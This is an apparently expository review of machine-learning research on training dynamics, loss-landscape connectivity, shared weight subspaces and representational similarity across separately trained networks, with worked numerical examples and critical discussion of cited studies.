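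Wide networks contain many such places because narrow networks fit inside them. Suppose a network of 10 units has reached its lowest possible loss, and an eleventh unit is added that copies one of the others. If the two copies split the original's outgoing weight between them, the larger network computes the same function, and its loss is still level at that point. Moving the two units' weights apart would usually lower the loss, so the point is generally a saddle. But while their weights are exactly equal, the two units receive equal updates and stay equal. A wide network can therefore behave like a narrower one for a long time, with each stage of learning adding the equivalent of one or a few units.

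A network can add this equivalent of a unit across all its units or almost entirely in one. In linear networks, the stages arise because modes grow at different rates, and each new mode extends over all the units. In the simplified attention model, the units are attention heads, and the stages arise because the heads themselves grow at different rates. Suppose the size of each head, v, follows dv/dt = v². If one head starts at 0.02 and another at 0.01, then by time 49 the first has reached 1 and the second is still at about 0.02. Under ordinary exponential growth, the second would always have been half the size of the first. Because a small initial lead grows so much, one head accounts for nearly all of what the network learns in that stage, while the others stay close to zero.

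Two networks can therefore have similar staircase-shaped loss curves even if each step involves all the units in one network and a single head in the other. The starting weights determine which head grows first, so a second run of the attention model could go through the same stages with different heads. The heads that have grown produce most of the output, but they have little to control because the other heads output almost nothing.

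Zhang and colleagues tested the distinction by changing the width of the networks and the strengths of the modes. Adding units made little difference to the linear network, but adding heads shortened the attention model's plateaus, because with more heads the largest starting values lie closer together. Giving all the modes equal strength removed every plateau except the first from the linear network, but only shortened those of the attention model. Small changes like these can reveal something about internal structure that the original loss curve doesn't.

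Not every network learns in stages. Large random starting weights shorten the plateaus and can remove them, and networks of tanh units probably don't move from saddle to saddle in general. The analysis of how training moves between saddles covers only two-layer networks. For deeper networks, Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture. They leave open which layers of a transformer would add units at each stage.

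### The directions that do the work

*Gradient Descent Happens in a Tiny Subspace* (Gur-Ari, Roberts and Dyer, 2018) suggested that training might be low-dimensional in weight space, at least within a single run. The paper compared the gradient, the list of slopes the training program uses to change each weight, with the Hessian, a table that describes the curvature of the loss. In a network that sorts images into ten classes, the loss curves steeply along about ten directions in weight space and is nearly flat along the others.

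Early in training, only a small part of the gradient lay in the steep directions, but the share soon rose to nearly 100%. The space spanned by the ten steep directions also changed little after about the first hundred steps. One of the networks had about 90,000 weights, so nearly all of its gradient lay in just ten of about 90,000 dimensions. Gur-Ari and colleagues found the same in several other networks and tentatively suggested that learning may happen in this tiny subspace. They reasoned that a small gradient descent step lowers the loss by about η‖g‖², where g is the gradient and η is the learning rate. If nearly all of g lies in the steep directions, following that part alone should lower the loss by nearly as much.

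*Does SGD Really Happen in Tiny Subspaces?* (Song, Ahn and Yun, 2025) examines stochastic gradient descent (SGD), the standard training method, which estimates each gradient from a small batch of examples. When Song and colleagues kept only the part of each update in the steep directions, the training loss stopped falling. They saw similar behaviour with large learning rates and with several other training methods, and they call the gradient's alignment with the steep directions "spurious".

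The loss L = 50x² + 0.5y² shows how this can happen with only two weights. It is steep in x and shallow in y. Suppose training starts at x = 0.1 and y = 1 with a learning rate of 0.02. The gradient is (10, 1), so 99% of its squared length lies along x. But each step only switches x between 0.1 and −0.1, which contribute equally to the loss. Updates in x alone therefore leave the loss at 1.0 forever, while updates in y alone bring it down towards 0.5, as full updates do. The estimated drop in loss from the first step, η‖g‖², is 2.02, which is more than the whole loss, but the actual drop is 0.02. The estimate is valid only for steps that are small relative to the curvature, and these steps are too large.

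Other groups have repeated the experiment on real networks. In *Accelerating Neural Network Training Along Sharp and Flat Directions* (2025), switching to updates only in the steep directions stopped learning, while switching to updates only in the remaining directions reduced the loss as much as ordinary training did. *Worker Disagreement Reveals Sharp Directions in Local SGD* (2026) describes the same split when several machines train copies of a network and periodically average them.

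The steep directions still matter. In an experiment reported in *BSFA* (2025), scaling the steep part of the update after 4,000 steps mainly affected how stable training was, while scaling the other part mainly affected how fast the loss fell. Networks trained without the steep part from the beginning often became unstable at larger learning rates. *Suspicious Alignment of SGD* (2026) derives a step-size limit for each part of the update, below which that part lowers the loss on average. Gur-Ari and colleagues' reasoning may therefore hold for small enough steps.

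The result also doesn't rule out learning in a small subspace of some other kind. *Understanding Gradient Descent through the Training Jacobian* (2024) chooses directions according to how a small change in the starting weights would alter the final ones. Training leaves the change almost unaltered along many directions, and a network that could move only along those learned nothing unless it had about 4,000 of them. Training shrinks the change along other directions, and about 300 of those were enough for effective learning. Both this study and Song and colleagues' experiment required an intervention to find which directions the network needed. Measuring where the gradient was largest had identified the wrong ones. Neither experiment shows how many units or heads are involved, since moving along a single direction in weight space can change every weight in the network.

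### Testing whether two runs are equivalent

Two runs can have similar loss curves without training in the same way, and their weights can look completely different just because the same units are in a different order. *Identifying Equivalent Training Dynamics* (Redman, Bello-Rivas and colleagues, 2024) proposes a stricter comparison based on *topological conjugacy*. Two dynamical systems are equivalent in this sense if some continuous, reversible relabelling of states turns every trajectory of one into a trajectory of the other. For linear systems, a simple test is to check whether their eigenvalues match.

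Training isn't linear, so Redman and colleagues use a method named after the mathematician Bernard Koopman. It takes a set of measurements, here the weights at several successive times, and finds the linear rule that best predicts the measurements at each step from those at the step before. The eigenvalues of this rule give the rates at which patterns grow, shrink or oscillate. Systems that settle to a stable fixed point are equivalent if their Koopman eigenvalues match. Reordering the units of a network doesn't change the eigenvalues.

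Networks A and B have identical eigenvalues near their shared attractor, so by this definition they behave equivalently there, although only B has a controlling unit. Comparing eigenvalues can therefore show that two processes differ, but not that they have the same structure of control.

Redman and colleagues first checked the method on two optimisation procedures that mathematicians had already proved equivalent, and the eigenvalues largely overlapped. They then used it on several kinds of network. Some wide networks that started from different random weights had nearly identical eigenvalues, which fits the idea of a common path. Networks with 5 hidden units appeared to train differently from networks with 40, but the evidence for that is weak. When the researchers randomly shuffled the eigenvalues between the two groups, 55% of the shuffles put the groups at least as far apart as they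 really were.

Redman and colleagues found a clearer difference between two convolutional networks, LeNet and ResNet-20. Both changed most in their first 100 steps and settled into steadier training after about 700, as earlier work on training phases had suggested. Their eigenvalues still differed in each of the first four blocks of 100 steps, and at most 4% of shuffles produced a gap as large as the real one. Redman and colleagues attribute the difference to architecture. But LeNet was trained on handwritten digits and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10 photographs, so the experiment can't separate the effect of architecture from the effect of data.

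In *grokking*, a network fits its training examples early but performs well on new ones only much later. Small transformers do this when they learn modular addition, which wraps around like the hours on a clock. If the training program keeps the overall size of the weights constant, the delay disappears. Redman and colleagues compared 20 networks trained with this constraint and 20 trained without it. Over the first 100 steps, the two groups had almost the same loss on new examples, but their eigenvalues already differed. The networks that would later grok had a pair of eigenvalues with magnitude above 1, which indicates a growing, unstable pattern. In the others, the corresponding pair had a magnitude of about 1, so the pattern neither grew nor shrank.

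Redman and colleagues suggest that grokking may be recognisable before it happens. But all the networks in one group had their weights held to a constant size, while the weights in the other group could grow. The difference in eigenvalues may simply reflect that constraint. Ruling this out would require comparing networks trained under the same rule, some of which grok and some of which don't.

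## Low-loss paths and shared subspaces in trained weights

Two training runs can follow nearly the same path in prediction space and end with very different weights. Researchers have still looked for two kinds of similarity in the weights. The first is a path between two trained networks along which the loss stays low, and the second is a small set of directions that describes the weights of many networks.

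### The barrier on a straight line

The simplest path between two networks of the same design is a straight line. If θ_A and θ_B are their lists of weights, the network at position t on the line has the weights p(t) = (1 − t)θ_A + tθ_B, where t runs from 0 to 1. Halfway along, every weight is the average of the two originals. The *loss barrier* is the largest value along the line of

L(p(t)) − [(1 − t)L(θ_A) + tL(θ_B)],

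where L is the loss. The part in square brackets is what the loss would be if it changed evenly from one end to the other. This is the definition in *Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* (2024). Khan, Nief and colleagues (2024), in *Deep Model Merging*, a survey of ways to combine trained networks, instead measure the rise from the average of the two end losses. The two measures agree when both networks have the same loss.

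Even two versions of the same network can have a barrier between them. Let relu(z) be z when z is positive and 0 otherwise. A network with two hidden units can compute f(x) = relu(x) − relu(−x), which equals x for every input. One unit handles positive inputs and has incoming and outgoing weights of 1. The other handles negative inputs, and both its weights are −1. Swapping the units changes the order of the weights but not the function. But 1 and −1 average to 0, so the network halfway between the two versions has only zero weights and outputs 0 for every input.

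At position t, both weights of one unit are 1 − 2t and both weights of the other are −(1 − 2t), which gives f(x) = (1 − 2t)²x. Suppose the task is to reproduce the input, the inputs are 1 and −1 equally often, and the loss is the mean squared error. The loss is 0 at both ends of the line and 1 in the middle, which is no better than ignoring the input.

Trained networks have high barriers too. In *Explaining Landscape Connectivity of Low-cost Solutions for Multilayer Nets*, Kuditipudi, Wang and colleagues (2019) measured loss and accuracy along the straight line between the weights of two VGG-11 image classifiers. The loss rose as high as 2.34, and accuracy fell as low as 10%, the same as guessing among ten classes.

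Jonathan Frankle and colleagues showed in 2020 that when two training runs branch off from the same partly trained network, the straight line between their final weights often has no loss barrier, even in large networks. A shared starting point can therefore produce this kind of similarity on its own.

### Aligning the units before averaging

A layer of 10 units has about 3.6 million possible orders, so two runs that learned exactly the same units would almost never have them in the same order. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in 2021 that these differences in order cause most of the loss barriers between separately trained networks, and that reordering one network's units to match the other's would remove them.

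Samuel Ainsworth and colleagues tested the idea in 2022. Their weight-matching method reorders one network's units to make its weights as similar as possible to the other's. In the two-unit example, the squared distance between the two lists of weights is 16 before the swap and 0 after it. A computer can quickly find the best order for a single layer. But reordering one layer also reorders the incoming weights of the next, and the best order for a whole network is too hard to find exactly. According to Khan and colleagues, the method approximates it by adjusting the layers in turn.

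Ainsworth and colleagues aligned two residual networks trained on CIFAR-10 photographs and found no loss barrier on the straight line between their weights. Their experiments also suggest that barriers shrink as networks get wider and that alignment is harder in deeper networks.

*Proving Linear Mode Connectivity of Neural Networks via Optimal Transport* explains why width helps. It considers a network with one hidden layer of N units, whose output is the average of the units' contributions. If N is large and the training steps are small, the units' weights develop almost independently. Each trained network then amounts to N random draws from the same distribution of units. Larger samples resemble each other more closely, so nearly every unit in one wide network has a close counterpart in the other, and averaging these pairs changes little. The paper proves that two wide enough networks of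 this kind, trained for the same time, have almost no barrier between them after their units are reordered.

This proof assumes distributed control, because the output averages all N units and each unit can contribute only a small share. Good alignment between two real networks is not evidence that they meet this assumption. Two copies of network B with their units in different orders would also align perfectly, with the controlling unit of one matched to the controlling unit of the other.

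### Going around the barrier

Before anyone tried alignment, researchers had looked for curved paths that go around the barrier. Timur Garipov and colleagues and, separately, Felix Draxler and colleagues reported such paths in 2018. One of the curves that Garipov's group used was the quadratic Bezier curve,

φ(t) = (1 − t)²θ_A + 2t(1 − t)θ + t²θ_B.

The curve runs from θ_A to θ_B, and the control point θ determines how it bends. The search keeps both trained networks fixed and trains only θ, which can start halfway between them, making the initial curve a straight line. The search picks a random t, builds the network with weights φ(t), and computes the gradient of its loss on a batch of examples. Since θ enters φ(t) with a factor of 2t(1 − t), the search multiplies the gradient by that factor and moves θ a small step in the direction that lowers the loss. It repeats this thousands of times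 with new values of t, then checks the loss at many points along the finished curve.

A linear network with a single hidden unit shows the effect. With incoming weight a and outgoing weight b, it computes abx. If the task is again to reproduce inputs of 1 and −1, the loss is (ab − 1)², which is zero whenever ab = 1. The weights (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are both perfect solutions, but their average, (1.25, 1.25), has a loss of 0.316. Moving θ from there to (0.75, 0.75) bends the path and keeps the loss along it below 0.0003.

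Draxler's method, AutoNEB, starts from the straight line and bends it gradually, using training steps to push points on the path towards lower loss.

In *Connecting Independently Trained Modes via Layer-Wise Connectivity*, Tian, Al-Ars and colleagues (2026) question how much of the evidence for curved paths came from independent networks. They found that the training script released by Garipov's group set the random seed to 1 by default. Anyone who ran the published command twice without changing the seed would start both networks from identical weights, and the only differences would come from random changes to the training images.

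Tian and colleagues trained two networks this way and a third with a different seed. They compared the networks layer by layer using cosine similarity, which is 1 for lists of weights that point in the same direction and 0 for lists at right angles. The similarity ranged from 0.45 to 0.98 for the pair with the default seed and was never above 0.08 for a pair with different seeds. They then used Garipov's search to connect the pair with different seeds, and the loss along the path exceeded 1.15, about half that of an untrained network.

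Tian and colleagues infer that the published curves joined closely related networks. The script alone isn't proof of this, because Garipov's group may have changed the seed for its own experiments. The failed search also involved only one pair of networks. But AutoNEB was unreliable too. In four attempts with its standard settings, the highest loss along the path ranged from 0.52 to 1.65.

### Moving one layer at a time

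Tian and colleagues offer a method that builds the path from thousands of small moves instead of fitting a curve:

1. Move the weights of a few chosen layers a small part of the way towards the destination, for example a thousandth of the remaining distance.
2. Rescale each moved layer so that its weights are as spread out as before.
3. Train the network briefly, until its loss is low again.
4. Rescale once more and repeat.

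Rescaling is necessary because averaging unrelated weights makes them smaller. If two lists of weights are uncorrelated and have the same variance, their average has half that variance. The choice of which layers to move together matters even more. Moving all layers together worked for a small network that reads handwritten digits but failed for ResNet-18, a larger image classifier. The team therefore usually begins with the layers nearest the input and adds later ones in order.

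Tian and colleagues connected at least ten pairs of independently trained networks for each of three main designs, including a small image transformer. The training loss stayed below 0.1 on every path, and after more tuning they found a ResNet-18 path where it stayed below 0.006. Loss on new images sometimes rose along the paths, however. Connecting one pair of ResNet-18 networks took 21 hours on a powerful processor.

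These results are good evidence that low-loss paths exist between independent networks, but weaker evidence that the paths are simple, because the method retrains the network after every move. They also don't show that early layers control later ones. The order of the layers follows the stages of processing, and later layers may just need to adjust once their inputs have changed.

Yao, Zhang and Tian (2026), in *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers*, extended the method to a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise step by step, and to NanoCLIP, which matches images with captions. The diffusion model's early and late layers work in pairs at the same image resolution, so the researchers moved each pair together, from the outermost to the innermost. In NanoCLIP, they alternated between the part that processes images and the part that processes text. Both networks required Adam,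 a training method that adjusts the step size separately for each weight, because ordinary gradient descent couldn't bring the loss back down after the moves.

The team connected one pair of each kind, though some layers ended slightly short of their targets. One researcher worked on both papers, so these results extend the earlier ones but don't independently confirm them.

Tian and colleagues conjecture that all the networks ordinary training produces for a given design may lie in a single connected region of low loss. No theory yet supports this in general.

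### How spare units open a path

In the two-unit network, every path that swaps the units' roles, however curved, reaches a loss of at least 0.5. One unit's incoming weight must change from 1 to −1, so at some point it is 0 and the unit outputs nothing. The other unit can respond to positive inputs or to negative ones, but not to both, so the network gets at least half of its inputs wrong.

A third unit with zero weights removes this barrier. Call the three units P, N and S, for positive, negative and spare.

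1. Change S's incoming weight to 1. Its outgoing weight is still 0, so the output doesn't change.
2. Gradually move P's outgoing weight to S. Both units now compute relu(x), so again nothing changes.
3. P is now idle. Change its incoming weight to −1 and move N's outgoing weight to it in the same way.
4. N is now idle. Change its incoming weight to 1 and move S's outgoing weight to it.

P and N have exchanged roles without any error along the way. The spare unit works like the empty square in a sliding puzzle.

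Kuditipudi and colleagues proved a general theorem on this principle. They call a network *ε-dropout stable* if, for each hidden layer, it is possible to keep some half of the units in that layer and in every later hidden layer, rescale their outputs, and set the other units' outputs to zero without raising the loss by more than ε. Any two such networks with the same architecture are connected by a path on which the loss never exceeds the higher of their two losses by more than ε.

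In a network with one hidden layer, the first step of the path reduces network A to its useful half by changing only the outgoing weights. The output is linear in those weights and the loss is convex in the output, so the loss along a straight line between two settings of them never exceeds the loss at the worse end. Half of the units are now idle, so their incoming weights can change freely. They take on the incoming weights of network B's useful half, and the outgoing weights then shift from A's half to B's. The last steps use the idle units to move B's units into their proper places, and then restore the other half of B.

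Deeper networks require more steps because their layers must be cleared one at a time, starting with the last hidden layer. Clearing an earlier layer involves copying the working units of the later layers into the idle half of those layers, then switching the output to the copy.

Kuditipudi and colleagues found that small convolutional networks trained on handwritten digits tended to be fairly dropout stable, even when trained without dropout, a method that randomly silences units during training. For each network, the team tried 20 random sets of surviving filters and kept the best. They also used a related construction to build a path between two VGG-11 networks trained with dropout. The loss stayed fairly low along this path, unlike on the straight line between the networks.

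Having more units than the task requires doesn't guarantee a zero-loss path between solutions. Kuditipudi and colleagues also proved that, for a hidden layer of any width, there is a task that two units can solve perfectly but for which some pairs of perfect solutions have no zero-loss path between them. By the first theorem, at least one solution in each pair needs more than half its units. However, these solutions are specially constructed, and training may never reach them.

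### Why a path doesn't show who is in control

The theorem shows that redundancy leads to connectivity, but redundancy does not imply distributed control. A network in which only 3 of 100 units affect the output is perfectly dropout stable, because the half that is kept can include those 3. The language models that Qin and colleagues broke by zeroing a few chosen units might be dropout stable for the same reason.

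Connectivity doesn't require redundancy either. The network that computes abx has only one hidden unit, and silencing it makes the output zero. Yet its solutions (2, 0.5) and (0.5, 2) are connected by the curve ab = 1, where every point is a perfect solution. The path exists because multiplying the incoming weight by any positive number and dividing the outgoing weight by the same number leaves the output unchanged.

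The same rescaling works if that unit drives 100 others. Doubling its incoming weight and halving all 100 outgoing weights leaves the network's function unchanged. Two such networks can therefore have a zero-loss path between them even though control in each is fully hierarchical, because silencing one unit silences the other 100. Low-loss paths are consistent with distributed control but aren't evidence for it.

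### Paths and generalisation strategies

A barrier may still reveal something about how two networks solve a task. In *Mechanistic Mode Connectivity* (2023), Ekdeep Singh Lubana and colleagues define two networks as mechanistically similar if their predictions are unaffected by changes to the same input features. For example, if one image classifier recognised cows by their shape and another by the grass behind them, changing the background would affect only the second classifier's predictions.

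Lubana and colleagues argue that if no low-loss straight line joins two networks, they rely on different features. This inference is safe only after the networks' units are aligned, because the two-unit network and its swapped version respond identically to every input yet have a loss barrier between them. They also found that ordinary fine-tuning (further training on a new dataset) can leave a network relying on the same misleading feature as before.

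In *Linear Connectivity Reveals Generalization Strategies* (2023), Jeevesh Juneja and colleagues found a similar pattern in language models. They compared text classifiers fine-tuned from a pretrained transformer on tasks such as deciding whether one sentence follows from another. The classifiers fell into clusters. Loss on new examples stayed low along a straight line between the weights of two classifiers in the same cluster, but rose to a high barrier between clusters. On specially written test sentences, classifiers in one cluster mostly ignored word order, while those in another used rules of thumb based on syntax.

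Models fine-tuned from the same pretrained ancestor can therefore generalise differently. The clusters show which features of a sentence a model uses, but not how many of its components detect them.

### One subspace for many networks

*The Universal Weight Subspace Hypothesis* (Kaushik, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2025) makes the stronger claim that trained networks of the same architecture converge, layer by layer, on a common low-dimensional subspace of weights, largely regardless of their starting weights or training data.

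Many of their models use LoRA, a fine-tuning method that trains few parameters. It leaves a pretrained weight table W₀ fixed and learns a small correction, the product of two narrow tables B and A, so the layer uses W₀ + BA. This correction is called an adapter, and its *rank*, the width of the narrow tables, limits how many directions it can use.

To find a shared subspace, Kaushik and colleagues collect the weight tables for one layer from many models and cut them into vectors, such as rows or columns. They subtract the average vector and find the directions that account for most of the variation. They can then rebuild a model using only those directions and measure how well it still works.

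For 500 adapters of the language model Mistral-7B, each trained on a different task, 16 or fewer directions per layer accounted for most of the variation in their weights. For a collection of roughly 500 vision transformers, the team rebuilt models from a 16-dimensional subspace. Accuracy fell from 94.4% to 94.1% for models that had helped define the subspace, and from 91.3% to 87.8% for five models from outside the collection.

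A third of a percentage point is a small loss for so much compression, but many of these models are relatives.

| Models | Number | Shared ancestor? |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B adapters | 500 | Yes, one base model |
| Vision transformers | about 500 | Uncertain |
| GPT-2 models | 177 | Uncertain |
| Fine-tuned LLaMA3-8B models | 50 | Yes |
| Fine-tuned Flan-T5 models | 8 | Yes |
| StyleGAN2 image generators | 20 | A few fine-tuned, the rest trained from scratch |
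| 3D shape generators | 20 | No, trained from scratch |
| ResNet-50 image classifiers | 9 | No, trained from scratch |

At least 558 of these roughly 1,280 models were fine-tuned from the same pretrained model as others in their group, and fewer than 50 are clearly independent. The vision transformers could include few independent networks, although Kaushik and colleagues describe their starting weights as varied. They collected these transformers from the model-sharing site Hugging Face without filtering them, and many models on that site are fine-tuned versions of a few popular ones.

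A shared ancestor matters because fine-tuning often changes weights only slightly. Suppose a pretrained layer has two columns of weights, (3, 0) and (−3, 0), and fine-tuning adds small random changes with a mean square of 0.01 to every entry. The average column is about (0, 0), so subtracting it removes almost nothing. One direction then accounts for 99.9% of the variation across all the fine-tuned models, and almost all of that comes from the pretrained weights. Subtracting the pretrained weights instead would leave only the random changes, which have no preferred direction. Kaushik and colleagues acknowledge that their way of subtracting the average departs from their theoretical analysis, in which the ancestor's weights do cancel.

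The adapters avoid this problem because the analysis includes only B and A, not W₀. But they can still inherit directions from their common base. The updates to a layer's weights depend on the activations that reach it, and at the start of fine-tuning those activations are the same for every adapter given the same text.

Random seeds may also matter. The adapters have rank 16, according to their file names, and LoRA training normally starts A with random values and B with zeros. If all 500 runs used the same seed, their A tables would have started with the same 16 directions. Comparing the starting tables would show whether this contributes to the result.

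The networks trained from scratch provide the fairest test. Kaushik and colleagues rebuilt ResNet-50 classifiers using only directions from other models. With enough directions to cover 80% of the variation, mean accuracy fell from 81.0% to 77.9%, and at 60% coverage it fell to 56.7%. This suggests some real overlap, though the sample was only nine networks.

The results for image generators are less informative because the team treated each 3 × 3 filter as a list of nine numbers, so a shared subspace could have at most nine dimensions. Leaving the target model out when choosing the directions barely changed the rebuilt images, which is unsurprising in such a small space.

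This kind of overlap is compatible with the earlier finding that no small set of directions captures separately trained networks. That study treated each whole network as one point, whereas Kaushik and colleagues split each layer into many short vectors. Suppose a layer has four columns, each a multiple of the same vector u. The multiples are 1, 1, −1 and −1 in one network and 1, −1, 1 and −1 in another. The two layers are at right angles when each is treated as one long vector, yet all eight columns lie along u.

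Kaushik and colleagues suggest that the architecture and the training method could each help to produce a shared subspace, but they don't establish the cause. Even if every network shared a subspace, we could infer little about control from it. In networks A and B, every column of the connection table lies along the direction that affects all 100 units equally, so a search for shared columns would find the same one-dimensional subspace in both. The two networks differ only in the rows, which hold each unit's incoming weights.

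## Whether separately trained networks learn the same representations and algorithms

Researchers compare activations to find out whether two networks with different weights represent the same inputs as similar. But the networks may have different numbers of units, and researchers usually can't know in advance which units correspond.

### What a similarity score measures

Most comparisons avoid this problem by using relations between inputs. An experimenter gives both networks the same m inputs and records the activations at one layer of each. For each network, the experimenter then tabulates how similar the activations are for every pair of inputs. Both tables have m rows and m columns, however many units the networks have.

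*Centred kernel alignment* (CKA) compares the two tables as wholes. Call them K and L. The entry Kᵢⱼ is the inner product of the first network's activations for inputs i and j, after subtracting that network's average activation. CKA treats each table as one long list of numbers and takes the cosine of the angle between the two lists:

CKA = ΣKᵢⱼLᵢⱼ / √(ΣKᵢⱼ² · ΣLᵢⱼ²)

The *mutual nearest neighbours* score uses much less of the tables. For each input, the experimenter lists the k other inputs closest to it in each network, then calculates what fraction of the k appear in both lists. The score is the average of this fraction over all inputs.

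Suppose two networks have one unit each, and the inputs are photographs of two cats, two dogs and two lorries. One network's unit gives 0 and 1 for the cats, 10 and 11 for the dogs, and 20 and 21 for the lorries. The other network's unit gives the same values, but with those for the dogs and lorries swapped. Every photograph has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, so the neighbour score with k = 1 is 1, the maximum. CKA is only 0.25, because the dogs are closer to the cats in one network and the lorries are closer in the other. Conversely, CKA can be above 0.99 while the neighbour score is 0 if both networks place four cats far away from four lorries but arrange the photographs differently within each group.

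Reordering a network's units or rotating its whole activation space changes neither score, so a high score doesn't show that individual units in the two networks do the same job.

### The Platonic hypothesis and its chance levels

*The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024), by Minyoung Huh and colleagues, proposes that as networks become more capable, they converge on a shared statistical model of reality, even when they are trained on different data and for different purposes. The name refers to Plato's idea that we perceive only shadows of an underlying reality. A photograph and its caption would be two such shadows. The hypothesis attributes the networks' similarity to a shared cause, the world that produced their data.

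The main evidence came from 1,024 Wikipedia pictures and their captions. Vision models received the pictures and language models the captions. The neighbour score with k = 10 was higher for better-performing language models, but it reached only 0.16, which means that 1.6 of each input's ten neighbours matched on average. Random pairing would give about 0.1 matching neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether 0.16 indicates poor alignment or strong alignment obscured by noise.

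The chance level matters much more for CKA. *From Plato to Aristotle* (Shi, Han and colleagues, 2026) gives it as √(PR_A·PR_B)/(m − 1), where m is the number of inputs and PR, the participation ratio, is the effective number of directions over which a layer's activations spread. With 1,024 inputs, two unrelated layers have an expected CKA of 0.10 if each spreads over 100 directions and 0.49 if each spreads over 500. Larger models tend to have wider layers, so their scores can rise even if they have nothing in common.

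Deeper networks are more likely to produce a high similarity score by chance. Researchers usually don't know which layers should match, so they compare every layer of one network with every layer of the other and report the highest score. This takes 144 comparisons for two 12-layer networks and 2,304 for two 48-layer networks.

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, correct for both effects with a permutation test:

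1. Compute the score for every pair of layers and keep the highest, s.
2. Shuffle the captions so that each picture has a random one, using the same shuffle at every layer.
3. Recompute all the scores and keep the highest. Repeat this a few hundred times with new shuffles.
4. Find the threshold c that chance scores exceed only about 5% of the time. The calibrated score is (s − c)/(1 − c), or zero if s is below c.

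Suppose a small model scores 0.30 against a threshold of 0.15, and a large one scores 0.50 against a threshold of 0.42. Their calibrated scores are 0.18 and 0.14, so the large model no longer scores higher.

Gröger and colleagues applied the test to 204 pairs, each with a vision model and a language model. Calibration lowered CKA's correlation with the language models' capability from 0.86 to 0.45, while the neighbour score's correlation stayed near 0.85. The models did not agree on distances, even between close neighbours. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an *Aristotelian* hypothesis, that networks converge on which inputs are near each other but not on the overall geometry. The original case for the Platonic hypothesis barely depended on CKA. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) quotes an observation that CKA showed only "a very weak trend".

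### Neighbours, trees and distances

You, Jang and colleagues (2026) point out in *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* that CKA is global and depends on distances, while the neighbour score is local and depends only on which inputs are closest. To separate these two differences, they needed a global measure that doesn't require distances to agree, so they counted the links shared by two networks' *minimum spanning trees*. A minimum spanning tree is the set of m − 1 links that joins all m inputs with the smallest total length. After calibration, this overlap was above chance for all 204 pairs and generally rose with model size, as the neighbour score did.

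They then weighted each shared link by how similar its lengths were in the two networks. The weight was exp(−|ln d₁ − ln d₂|/τ), where d₁ and d₂ are the link's rescaled lengths and τ sets the tolerance. If the lengths differ by 10%, the weight is 0.91 when τ is 1 and 0.39 when τ is 0.1. At τ = 0.1, the average neighbour score fell to 39% of its original value and the average tree score to 35%. Some drop is inevitable because the weights can't exceed 1. But the tendency for larger models to agree more also weakened as the tolerance shrank. You and colleagues conclude that models converge on relations between inputs, both locally and globally, and much less on distances.

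Shi and colleagues doubt that the minimum spanning tree is a global measure, because it always contains the link from each input to its nearest neighbour if no two distances are equal. In their measurements, these links made up about 88% of the links that two trees shared. The other links agreed more often than expected by chance, but this agreement showed no established trend with model size.

Shi and colleagues also question whether the CKA trend disappears. When the score is a maximum over layers, the pair of layers with the highest chance level sets the threshold, even if a different pair gave the best match. Calibration changed the correlation between size and CKA from 0.68 to −0.85 in the LLaMA-1 family of language models, but only from 0.93 to 0.89 in the Pythia family. When they calibrated at a fixed layer instead, the trend kept its direction in all four families they tested, though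 two of those families had only three sizes each, too few for a reliable trend. Data preparation also mattered. Without a step that clips extreme activations, the trends of both CKA and the neighbour score reversed at the middle layer in the BLOOMZ family.

The scores also depend on the size of the test set. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) reports that the link between neighbour scores and language performance weakens on larger collections. Shi and colleagues found that the median score between vision and language models fell from 0.091 with 256 pictures to 0.0085 with 16,384. However, the ten closest of 16,384 pictures are much closer together than the ten closest of 256, so the larger test is stricter. Its chance level is also lower, which makes 0.0085 about 14 times chance and 0.091 only 2.3 times chance. There is good evidence that vision and language models share some neighbours, but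 it is still unclear whether they share a global geometry and whether scaling them up brings them closer to it.

### Similarity after one pass through the data

Knowing when similarity appears may help identify its cause. Kapoor, Srivastava and Khosla (2025), in *Bridging Critical Gaps in Convergent Learning*, trained pairs of image classifiers from different random weights and compared them after each *epoch* (one full pass through the training images). They rotated one network's activations to fit the other's as closely as possible and measured the correlation between them. Nearly all the eventual similarity was present after the first epoch, long before accuracy stopped improving. The layers closest to the input were already similar before any training.

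Kapoor and colleagues attribute this mainly to the statistics of the images and the biases of the architecture, not to the finished solution of the task. Their networks trained without labels also became similar in the first epoch, which supports this explanation. But one epoch of ImageNet contains more than a million photographs, and the classifiers are already learning to recognise objects during it. Kapoor and colleagues acknowledge that they didn't measure when within the epoch the similarity arose and that their scores might miss later changes. The result is therefore stronger evidence against the finished solution being the main cause than against the task being the main cause.

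They also tested whether individual units match by pairing each unit of one network with its best counterpart in the other, then repeating the pairing after randomly rotating one network's activations. In convolutional networks, rotation almost always lowered the matching score. In ResNet-18 networks trained on ImageNet, the highest score of any layer fell from 0.72 to 0.58. Convolutional networks therefore share some individual units as well as an overall arrangement of inputs. In vision transformers, rotation made no difference.

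### Whether hard tasks force networks to be alike

Kapoor and colleagues present the early similarity as a challenge to the *contravariance principle* (Cao and Yamins, 2024), which holds that harder tasks have fewer solutions, so networks that solve them must be more alike. *Contravariance Theory* (Yamins and Nayebi, 2026) turns the principle into theorems.

The theorems depend on which units a task uses. Suppose each unit receives a weighted sum z and outputs relu(z). The unit is *used* if z is positive for some of the task's inputs and negative for others, and if the next layer receives the unit's output. A task's difficulty for a given layer, m, is the smallest number of used units that lets a network of that design reach a chosen loss. A layer is *minimal*, roughly, if each of its units makes a contribution that the others don't duplicate or cancel.

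One theorem applies when the weighted sums z of two networks are related by a linear map plus a constant at two consecutive layers. Each used unit in the earlier layer of one network then has its own counterpart in the other, with the same z up to a scale factor. In a layer of d units, at least a fraction m/d must match this way.

The proof relies on the bend in relu(z) at z = 0. Suppose two units in one network receive z₁ and z₂, and two units in the other receive z₁ + z₂ and z₁ − z₂. A linear map relates these two pairs of inputs exactly. But the first network's outputs bend where z₁ or z₂ is zero, and the second's bend where z₁ and z₂ are equal or opposite. A linear map can't change where these bends occur, so if the next layer uses these units, no linear map can relate the two networks at that layer. The two networks can match at both layers only if their units match.

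A second theorem assumes only that the final layers match, but it applies only to minimal networks. Under these conditions, the networks' units also match in every earlier layer, except when the weights belong to a set that randomly drawn weights have zero probability of landing in. Yamins and Nayebi call this *zippering*.

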